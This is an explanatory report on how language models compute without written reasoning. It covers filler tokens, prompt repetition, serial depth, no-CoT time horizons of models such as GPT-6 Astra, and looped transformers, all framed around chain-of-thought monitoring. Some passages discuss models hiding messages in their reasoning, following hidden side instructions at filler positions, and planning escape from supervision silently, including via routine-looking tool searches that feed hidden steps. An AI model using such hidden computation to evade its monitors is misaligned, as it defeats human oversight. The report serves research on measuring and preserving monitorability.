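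These are steps of arithmetic, not reasoning, and most of them are spent adding up long lists of numbers. The figures are still useful for comparing designs, which differ greatly. According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth also grows slowly as models get bigger. Among open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model needs 16 times as many to become twice as deep. Redwood estimates that doubling depth this way takes three to four years at the historical pace, whereas a second loop through the layers would double it immediately.

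DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of two open models with unusually high depth for their number of layers. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers until its rows and columns balance. Each run adds 100 steps to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But the procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing the model has learned, so it could not hide any reasoning. Redwood calls counting these steps a flaw in its definition of depth.

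Kimi-K3 is harder to judge because it replaces some ordinary attention with a mechanism that carries a running state from token to token. A parallel calculation can produce the same result without going through the tokens one at a time, so the mechanism adds moderate depth, but it does a substantial amount of computation. Redwood finds the design somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the same depth came from more layers.

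### What models do with their depth

A bound on depth limits what a model could compute with any set of parameters, but some evidence suggests that current models stay well below that limit. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured which layers matter when Llama and Qwen 3 models work on problems with several steps. If each step of an arithmetic calculation built on the last, later steps should use deeper layers than earlier ones, but they did not. The models also made little use of the second half of their layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models did not use noticeably more layers on harder tasks, and that Qwen-2.5 models did not use significantly more of their depth after training on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1.

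The training examples also affect whether a model learns a method that its layers could support. A transformer whose depth grows with log n can check for routes of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to find out whether two points in a network are connected. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) found that models learn a general method of this kind only with the right training data. Such results describe particular models and training methods, and better training could bring later models closer to the bound without adding depth.

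The bound can also mislead in the other direction, since a model with little depth may still do something dangerous without writing. It can consider many options in parallel, which takes width, or recall an answer from memory. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin in Haiku is a small example of recall. Training can put much more into memory than that, and Redwood does not count the computation done in training towards a model's depth. It warns in particular about distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A shallow model might learn from a deeper one a skill it could not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

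Depth is also a poor measure of the total amount of hidden work. If thousands of copies of a latent-reasoning model work together by exchanging text, people can read what passes between their hidden computations. If the copies exchange activations instead, their work becomes one much larger hidden computation, although the longest chain of steps may be hardly any longer. Redwood suggests tracking the size of the largest such computation separately. It also recommends testing directly what models can do without a chain of thought, although the results depend on how well the testers get the model to use its full ability.

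## Computing over filler tokens

Filler tokens can give a model more room for hidden computation without any change to its layers. Suppose software inserts a hundred dots between a question and its answer. The dots carry no information about the question, but the model computes activations at each one, and the position that produces the answer can attend to them all. This lets the model do more computation in parallel without increasing the number of sequential steps. Filler tokens are an extreme case for anyone who supervises a model by reading its text, since both the user and the provider see only dots.

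In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) review tests in which large models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler dots before the answer than without them. They then trained small models on a puzzle that should need filler, to find out whether transformers cannot use it or had not learned to.

### Finding three numbers that cancel

In the puzzle, called 3SUM, a model reads a list of numbers and says whether any three of them add up to zero. It adds each digit separately and drops anything it would normally carry, so 73 + 27 is 90. Take the list 01, 10, 73, 27, which has six pairs:

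- 01 + 10 = 11
- 01 + 73 = 74
- 01 + 27 = 28
- 10 + 73 = 83
- 10 + 27 = 37
- 73 + 27 = 90

Adding 10 to the last sum gives 00, and 10 is on the list, so the answer is "True".

None of the six sums depends on another, so a model given six dots can compute them all in a single layer, one at each dot. In the next layer, the model searches the list at each dot for a number that would cancel that dot's sum. It then checks at the answer position whether any of the searches succeeded. A list of twelve numbers has 66 pairs and needs more dots, but the computation still takes three steps. Without dots, the model has to fit all of this into the positions of the list itself.

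Pfau and colleagues used a four-layer model with 34 million parameters. On lists of twelve numbers, models trained with dots were right every time. Models trained without dots were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as long. On lists of six numbers, models could learn the task with or without dots. The researchers also froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. It reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the dots, so the activations at the dots contained computation used for the answer.

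In a second puzzle, the model had to count pairs that cancel in a list whose digits had all been shifted. The size of the shift appeared only at the end of the list, so the model could not start work while reading. The filler here was the list repeated with dots in between, and it raised accuracy from 79% to 94%.

The models learned to use dots when half of their training examples spelled out the pair sums and the other half had dots in the same place. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. When the written working had later steps that depended on earlier ones, models failed to transfer the skill to dots in eight runs out of nine. Most human reasoning has that form, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. They expected the skill to emerge later if ordinary text contained enough working with independent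 steps.

### Counting to 300 before answering

By the end of 2025, some commercial models could use filler tokens, apparently without training aimed at it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. One was to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. Greenblatt also began the model's reply with "Answer:", which left it no room to write out its working.

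With the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. A reader of the post suggested that the prompt's wording might be responsible, since it told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt then varied the wording and the filler separately:

| What followed or accompanied the problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% |
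| Counting to 300, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Counting to 300, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Counting to 300, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| A promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |
| 300 words of dummy Latin text | 51% |
| Four more copies of the problem | 51.2% |

The promise alone did almost nothing, so the gain came from the tokens.

On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59%, but counting to 1,000 raised it only to about 56%. Other recent Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 did not. Gemini 3 Pro gained seven points on the competition problems but lost 21 on arithmetic. Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic, which most of the competition problems also require.

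### Repeating the question

Repeating the problem worked about as well as counting for the strongest Claude models and more reliably for weaker models, but it may work for a different reason. Each position can take in only what comes before it, so a model processes the start of a problem without access to the end. When the problem is repeated, every position in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy.

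In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested this in early 2025 on seven commercial models, which they told not to reason. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly worsened them. The gains were largest where order mattered most, such as multiple-choice questions with the options before the question. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length as the repeated prompt did not improve accuracy, so the benefit for these models came from rereading. An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating questions neither helped nor harmed the models it tested on three question-answering datasets, so the effect also depends on the task and on which part of the prompt is repeated.

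Rereading may not explain all of Greenblatt's results. On arithmetic, a second copy of the problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 55%, and five copies raised it to 60%. The copies after the second repeated the same text, but they gave the model more positions to compute at.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, names of animals and the word "pause". Their three tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, multi-step arithmetic like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in a piece of code. These are some of their results with ten solved examples in the prompt and the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler:

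| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

The researchers' headline figure is a gain of up to 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but that number is unreliable because the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies, against instructions. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining problems were probably easier. With Opus 4.5 they could prevent this by writing the start of each reply themselves, which Anthropic's API no longer allows for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 has the same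 restriction, but it could already solve nearly all of these problems immediately, so there was little room for filler to improve its score.

The best filler differed between models. Almost every kind helped Opus 4.5, and counting helped most. For the open model Qwen3-235B, random numbers and digits of pi lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples and raised it when there were ten. The newer Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy fell from 91% to almost zero after lists of animals or fruits, because it stopped giving short answers and produced long outputs instead. Filler can therefore change the kind of text a model produces, as well as giving it room to compute.

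That makes some large gains hard to interpret. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) added spaces, dots, dashes and other characters to prompts for open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, and the larger ones gained much less. In Greenblatt's tests, by contrast, weaker models gained least. Jang and colleagues suggest that small models need the extra capacity more. But 12.4 points is the best result from a search over six characters and many lengths. They also scored these questions by comparing the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, so anything that shifts a small model's preference among the letters would change the score.

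### A second task alongside the first

A model might use filler to work on something other than the user's question. Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 multiplication problems and an instruction, which a user would not see, to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. The model followed this instruction for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, while its accuracy on the other problems stayed the same. Filler did not significantly improve how often the model followed two harder rules, one of which was to reply "N/A" when the product leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3.

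Qwen3-235B went from never following the odd-number rule to following it 98.8% of the time, but its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 69% to 52%. The rule is also easy to apply without multiplying, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so a model can check just the last digit of each factor. The experiment shows that filler can help a model follow an additional instruction. Baherwani and colleagues did not test whether a model would use filler to pursue a goal of its own or to get past a monitor, and they do not claim that it would.

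Ordinary words can also serve as filler. In a related experiment, Opus 4.5 had to write "the quick brown fox" repeatedly before answering an arithmetic problem it had seen at the start. After one repetition, it solved problems with about five operations half the time, and after 240, it did the same for problems with about six. Thousands more repetitions brought no further benefit, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed no clear gain at any length. Opus 4.5 did no better when it wrote its own prose than when the researchers supplied it, so there was no sign that it chose its words to help with the arithmetic. An agent that writes pages of routine output therefore gets some extra capacity for other work, but the gain levels off quickly.

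### What DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 computed at the dots

Accuracy alone cannot show what happens at the filler positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internal activity of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using questions whose intermediate values they knew in advance. For example, to answer "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon", the model needs 74 and 6 before it can produce 80.

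Filler helped on all four kinds of question, though by very different amounts. DeepSeek V3 improved from 21% to 24% when adding two facts and from 54% to 72% when adding a given number to one fact. The largest gain, from 31% to 61%, came on small systems of equations, such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?", with unneeded equations mixed in. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences worked less well.

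In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally placed about 16% of its attention on the question. With filler dots present, that fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the dots. The dots attended to the question and to one another, so information passed from the question through the dots to the answer.

The researchers read the dots with the "logit lens", which converts activations from a middle layer into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two numbers recalled from memory, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, which suggests that the model had recalled both numbers but failed to add them.

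To check that the model uses these numbers, the researchers transplanted parts of the KV cache. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 and another person's age plus 93. They ran both questions, then replaced the keys and values at one question's dots with those from the other. The other question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For sums of two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the dots, while transplanting the remaining 41 had little effect.

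Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. Their software applied the logit lens to every dot in the second half of the layers, removed tokens that were common across all questions, and listed the 50 strongest that remained. Another language model, which was given neither the question nor the answer, guessed the intermediate values from this list. The better of the two models tested in this role had the correct values among its top guesses for 82–94% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

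Some of that success depends on clues in the list. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the judge had been using words such as the names of elements, and its success rate fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed everything except numbers. On the systems of equations, which contain no such clues, the software recovered the middle value 82% of the time with or without a judge.

Computation that is hidden from readers of the text can therefore be partly visible to someone with access to the activations. The method worked for numbers, cities and elements, which correspond to particular tokens. An intention to deceive might have no such token. The models in this study also had not been trained to conceal anything, and outsiders cannot apply the method to closed models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT.

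### Extra computation and other explanations

Filler gives the model more positions to compute at, but it also moves the answer further from the question, changes how attention is spread, and may act as a cue about what comes next. Greenblatt ran a control in which the prompt said there would be filler but none followed. This rules out the prompt's description as the cue, but not the filler itself.

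Moving the filler is a better test, because the model cannot use information about the question at positions that come before it. Opus 4.5 gained about nine points when Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" after a multiplication problem. With the same words before the problem, it gained under two points, and on arithmetic it had a small loss. Brauer and colleagues also found no benefit from filler before the question. If filler helped only by lengthening the prompt or setting a tone, its position should matter less.

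However, Baherwani and colleagues found an accuracy gain that cannot have come from hidden multiplication at the filler tokens. Counting raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% when the prompt had no solved examples. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The gain may have come from, for example, a change in how the answer position distributed its attention. Baherwani and colleagues also cite Shi and colleagues (2025), who attributed similar gains to a general shift in activations and reproduced them by shifting the activations directly.

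No single explanation fits every model. The cache transplants are strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute at the dots, and the effect of position suggests that Opus 4.5 does too. For a model that no one has examined in either way, a higher score with filler is not enough to show that it is reasoning at the filler tokens.

Even when a model does compute at the dots, the process differs from a chain of thought. On the systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 computed the intermediate values in the same order across its layers with or without dots. The dots spread this work over more positions, which evidently made it more reliable, but the model still had to finish the whole chain in one pass through its layers. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

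### Training models to use blank positions

Filler slightly helps models that were not trained to use it, so Baherwani and colleagues tested whether training Qwen3-235B would increase the benefit. They rewarded the model for correct products and let it choose its own filler, and it soon used some of the 17 kinds much more often than others. Its multiplication improved greatly, but it improved equally without filler. On 10,000 problems, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% with none, a difference that chance could explain. Training Qwen to imitate filler written by Opus 4.5 did not make filler more useful either, because the useful part of Opus's computation was in its activations and not in the text that Qwen learned to copy.

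Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, had more success by supervising the intermediate steps, as Pfau and colleagues had done. They added "memory blocks" after the question, each made of a few new tokens with no meaning. In the first stage of training, the model had to predict the next step of a written solution after each block, using only the question and the blocks, without seeing the earlier written steps. In the second stage, it had to predict the final answer after every block.

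They trained three small models this way on 386,000 school mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems:

| Model | Direct answer | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

Because the blocks are the same for every question, the model can process them all in parallel. The 1-billion-parameter model began its answer after 16 milliseconds, as fast as when it answered directly, compared with 420 milliseconds when it wrote out its reasoning first. This speed gives companies a commercial reason to want this kind of hidden computation.

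The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the memory blocks, because the models that answered directly had trained only on questions and answers, while the others had also trained on written solutions. After the second stage, accuracy changed little across a wide range of block numbers and sizes, so adding blocks did not work like adding reasoning steps. The gap between memory blocks and written reasoning was widest in the largest model, at 18 points.

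### How much the gains matter

Models without special training do much worse with filler than with written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 51% of Greenblatt's competition problems with filler and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Greenblatt also measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing, based on how long they take a skilled person. Repeating the problem increases this length by a factor of about 1.3, Greenblatt estimates, and the benefit of filler levels off at the same point. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a length of roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5, which would rise to about four if the same factor held.

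A factor of 1.3 would not let a model plan a long operation without writing out its reasoning. It matters more for tasks close to the limit of what a model can do without writing. On those tasks, a monitor may wrongly conclude from the lack of written reasoning that the model could not have worked something out. Tests that ask for an immediate answer can also underestimate a model unless the testers try filler and repetition.

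The delay in discovering this ability is another reason to test for it. The earliest model Greenblatt found to benefit from repetition was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, more than a year and a half before the post appeared. Greenblatt argues that researchers should not be discovering such abilities so long after they emerge.

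## Tests of GPT-6 Astra and earlier models without written reasoning

Researchers measure what a model can do without written reasoning by its no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, estimated a horizon of three minutes for GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later, and two groups of outside testers estimated its horizon at around half an hour. The margins of error are wide because the result depends on which tasks the testers choose, how they estimate human times and how they fit a curve to the scores.

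### Turning an immediate answer into a length of time

One problem in Greenblatt's filler tests asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. A student might take two minutes to reason that the first tentacle can go with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five and the next with any of three, which makes 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. The model has to reply "105" immediately.

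Testers first have to stop the model from writing anything but the answer. They could switch reasoning off in GPT-5.5, but OpenAI offers no such setting for Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the *Think Fast* researchers, therefore used a low reasoning effort and a prompt telling the model that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and must begin its reply with the answer. OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens was zero for essentially every reply, though outsiders can't verify this because they never see those tokens. Most of the tasks ask for a single token so that the model can't do its working in the visible reply.

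Next, each problem needs an estimate of how long a person would take to solve it. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning allowed, estimate the time a typical entrant in the AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school students, would need. Greenblatt found the estimates roughly reasonable. If they were all double the true times, the measured horizon would also be double its true length.

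Finally, the testers correct the scores for lucky guesses and fit a curve that relates success to human time. Greenblatt took this method from METR, a nonprofit that uses it to measure how long a task AI agents can complete when they may reason freely. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. One fit for Astra has h = 18.7 minutes and k = 0.554. It predicts 78% success on two-minute tasks such as the octopus problem, 34% on tasks of an hour and 14% on tasks of eight hours.

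Astra's success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer, so 18.7 minutes is a poor guide to what it can do reliably. On the same curve, its success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of about a minute and a half or less.

### The June forecast

The public tasks in *Think Fast* go beyond mathematics and include science questions, puzzles, predicting whether code passes its tests, and spotting sabotage in the records of another AI model's work. GPT-5.5's horizon on the short-answer tasks was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes.

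The researchers also made a forecast based on models from 2019 to April 2026. Their median prediction was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Reaching 30 minutes would be a tenfold rise over roughly four years, or one doubling every year or so.

### GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks

On September 7, 2026, four days after Astra's release, the researchers ran it on 37 of these benchmarks. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. The gains were very uneven:

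| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |
| Catching sabotage from an agent's actions | 56% | 54% |

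The last row shows the share of sabotage cases that each model caught when the testers limited false alarms to 1.5%.

The researchers conclude that Astra is much better at serial reasoning. Its results on chains of lookups support this, since it followed up to ten lookups without an error. But the gains were small on Sudoku and KenKen, which also seem to need serial reasoning.

Filler tokens raised some of these scores further. Counting to 500 after the problem added 12.4 points to Astra's score on competition mathematics, about twice what Opus 4.5 gained from counting to 300 on a similar set. But ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points on a set of questions about strategic scheming with numerical answers.

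### Why the estimate runs from 8 minutes to an hour

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Testers call such benchmarks saturated because they can no longer measure the limits of a model's ability. Astra also failed many puzzles that people solve quickly, so the time people need for a task only weakly predicted whether Astra would fail it. The curve fitted to its success rate against human solving time was almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% depended heavily on tasks that the suite lacked.

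The researchers therefore imagined ten further benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every one of them wrong. This choice matters a great deal:

| Tasks in the calculation | Astra's no-CoT time horizon |
|---|---|
| The 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same, without the saturated ones | 9.2 minutes |
| The 31 plus ten imaginary benchmarks | 18.7 minutes |
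| All 37, including tasks that call for longer output, plus ten imaginary benchmarks | 25.4 minutes |

Leaving out the saturated benchmarks probably makes the estimate too low, because it discards the tasks that Astra does best. Adding the imaginary benchmarks to the short-answer ones gives a 95% interval of 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers' own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

A commenter on their post objected that anyone who trusts the curve has no reason to assume zero success on very long tasks, because the curve does not predict it. Indeed, the fit to the real short-answer benchmarks predicts that Astra would solve about 42% of eight-hour tasks. The researchers replied that they could learn little from such a curve when so many tasks are saturated, and that success on tasks of many hours would be surprising from a model that fails at KenKen. They also varied the number and length of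 the imaginary tasks. The median estimate stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours, a wide range but well below the seven hours that the same procedure gave without them.

The length of task that Astra completes 80% of the time depends much less on the assumption. It is about one minute without the imaginary benchmarks and a minute and a half with them. A monitor concerned with what Astra can do reliably without written reasoning should probably give this figure more weight than the half-hour one.

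### The AI Security Institute's figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra could do many more tasks with reasoning switched off than earlier models could. These include tasks that require an immediate number, where the model cannot move its working into the visible answer or its use of tools. OpenAI calls this ability concerning because it leaves a monitor with little to examine besides the model's actions, and says it has no current plans to let customers switch reasoning off.

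Withholding the option to turn reasoning off does not remove Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. With reasoning on, Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often left them empty or nearly empty.

The system card also includes the first measurement by AISI, which tested Astra on competition mathematics before its release. AISI estimated a horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had limited time for the tests and warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which could have inflated the estimate.

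In December AISI returned to the question in its wider study of monitorability. It had predicted in May that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention, and Taylor and colleagues tested new models to track whether this was happening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

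These figures are closer to those in *Think Fast* than they look. Competition mathematics is one of Astra's better subjects, and on that benchmark alone *Think Fast* gives a median estimate of 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. The mixed suite includes puzzles that lower the overall figure and saturated tasks that raise it. The horizon also depends on whose solving times are used, since a problem that takes a contest finalist ten minutes might take an ordinary student an hour.

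AISI's two results also differ, partly because the December comparison is with the best of the earlier models and the September one is with GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, Astra's horizon is roughly seven to nine times as long as that of earlier models. This ratio is more trustworthy than either figure in minutes, because a consistent error in the human times would cancel out.

The June forecast was too low by any of these estimates. Even 8 minutes, the bottom of the *Think Fast* team's range, is more than the researchers had expected before 2028, and their central estimates put Astra around the level they had forecast for the end of the decade. GPT-5.5's interval was wide enough to contain all of these figures for Astra, but the gains on individual benchmarks leave little doubt that there was some improvement. It is less clear whether the faster pace will last. If Astra runs its layers several times,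 as the press has reported, part of the jump could come from a design change that later models cannot easily repeat every few months.

### What pretraining contributes

OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models affect monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues, with Pachocki among the advisers. The researchers used two indirect measures: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and CoT controllability, which is how well it can change or leave out parts of its chain of thought when asked.

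Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability.

Wang and colleagues judge pretraining by the perplexity of the base model, which is the model as it stands after learning to predict a huge body of text and before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it is given. If the text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at place i, then

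perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

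Lower perplexity plausibly goes with more ability to solve problems without written reasoning, because training text often gives results without the working, and a model that can calculate within a forward pass predicts those results better. An invoice might list 36 items at $47 each and then a total of $1,692. To predict the total well, a model has to do the multiplication before it predicts the first digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it added 36 to 1959 to predict the year of a journal volume.

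Most tokens need no calculation, and perplexity also averages over grammar, facts and style. A small improvement in perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee a particular gain in mathematics, and the relationship between the two has to be measured.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects such measurements and concludes that improvements in perplexity consistently come with better performance without a chain of thought. The post also accepts that changes of architecture can add to the effect. It asks all leading companies to publish how the two measures relate in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

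A correlation across models does not show what causes the improvement. Companies usually lower perplexity by making models larger and training them on more text, which also gives them more layers and more memorized facts. A company deciding whether to add layers would need to know which of these matters most. The distinction matters less for forecasting the next generation of models, since the changes tend to occur together.

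The result is evidence against the view that companies can keep reasoning visible simply by avoiding certain designs. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, and a developer could hardly give that up to keep a model dependent on written reasoning. This fits Pachocki's remark in September that the decline in monitorability did not depend on architecture. Some architectural changes do add to a model's ability to reason without writing, so avoiding them would slow the trend but not stop it.

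Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that the results together suggest models are becoming harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

### Memorized answers and shortcuts

A model might answer the octopus problem correctly by recalling 105 rather than calculating it, since the number of ways to pair eight objects is a textbook result. Testers can guard against this by changing the problem, for example by forbidding two particular tentacles from sharing a pair of handcuffs. This rules out 15 of the arrangements and changes the answer to 90, so a model that had only memorized 105 would get it wrong. Contest problems and their solutions circulate widely online, so AISI's warning about contamination applies to most tests of this kind.

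Recall is less likely to explain success on long chains of lookups through arbitrary tables. But a model could finish a chain of ten lookups in four rounds by using the shortcut from the shell game, so Astra's perfect score shows that it reaches the end of the chain, but not how many dependent steps it uses.

Human time can also mislead when people are slow for reasons that do not affect a model. The longest horizon that *Think Fast* could estimate for Astra on a single short-answer benchmark was 2.6 hours, for catching sabotage from an agent's actions. Yet Astra caught slightly fewer cases there than GPT-5.5 did. People presumably spend much of their time on this task reading long records, which a transformer takes in all at once. At the other extreme, Astra's horizon was 15 seconds for KenKen, and it was under three minutes on eight of the 16 benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate.

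### Mathematics and planning

Supervisors worry more about models planning without written reasoning than about models doing mathematics that way. AISI measured only mathematics, where a problem contains everything needed to solve it and has one right answer. Planning to escape supervision would require finding out what the safeguards are, guessing how people will react and changing course when an attempt fails. The *Think Fast* suite comes somewhat closer to testing such planning with its questions about strategic scheming, though answering them is easier than carrying out a strategy. Astra scored 92% on the questions that call for a number, up from 68% for GPT-5.5, and 85% on the open-ended ones, up from 36%.

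In its own tests, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal longer reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the danger of a model evading its monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need no chain of thought. If so, the no-CoT horizon roughly measures the range of those tasks.

Readers of the *Think Fast* team's post disagreed about whether half an hour is enough to be dangerous. One argued that a person needs only four minutes to wonder about escaping and think of a harmless-looking way to investigate, and that a model on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another thought that, if companies are competent, 15 to 60 minutes is too little for long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, but worried more about the trend.

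In an ordinary transformer, a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. Thirty separate minutes of silent work therefore do not amount to a half-hour chain of thought unless the text carries each result forward. But an agent writes text whenever it uses a tool, and a search that looks routine to a monitor could bring back exactly the information that the next silent step needs.

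## Running the same layers several times in Huginn and GPT-6 Astra

Engineers can increase a model's serial depth without making it write more text by running the same layers more than once before each token. Models built this way are called looped transformers, and the technique is also called recurrent depth. It dates back to the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's design, so looping is easier to study in Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) explains how Huginn was built and trained.

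### One token's path through Huginn

Huginn has only eight layers: two opening layers, a block of four that repeats, and two closing layers. Suppose it receives the question "What is 17 × 24 + 9?" The opening layers turn the tokens into activations, e. Software then fills a second set of activations, s₀, with random numbers. The repeated block takes in e and s₀ and puts out s₁, then takes in e and s₁ and puts out s₂, and so on for r loops. Finally, the closing layers turn the last state into a probability for each possible next token. If P stands for the opening layers, R for the repeated block and C for the closing layers, then

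e = P(question)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

next-token probabilities = C(sᵣ)

With r loops, the data passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. For 32 loops that is 132 layers, about twice the 62 in Gemma 3 27B.

The block receives e in every loop so that it can keep using the question while it revises its state. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which starts from a random guess and uses the data at each step to improve it. The random starting state makes the model more likely to reach a similar result wherever it begins. When the researchers started the loops from several states, the activations followed similar paths.

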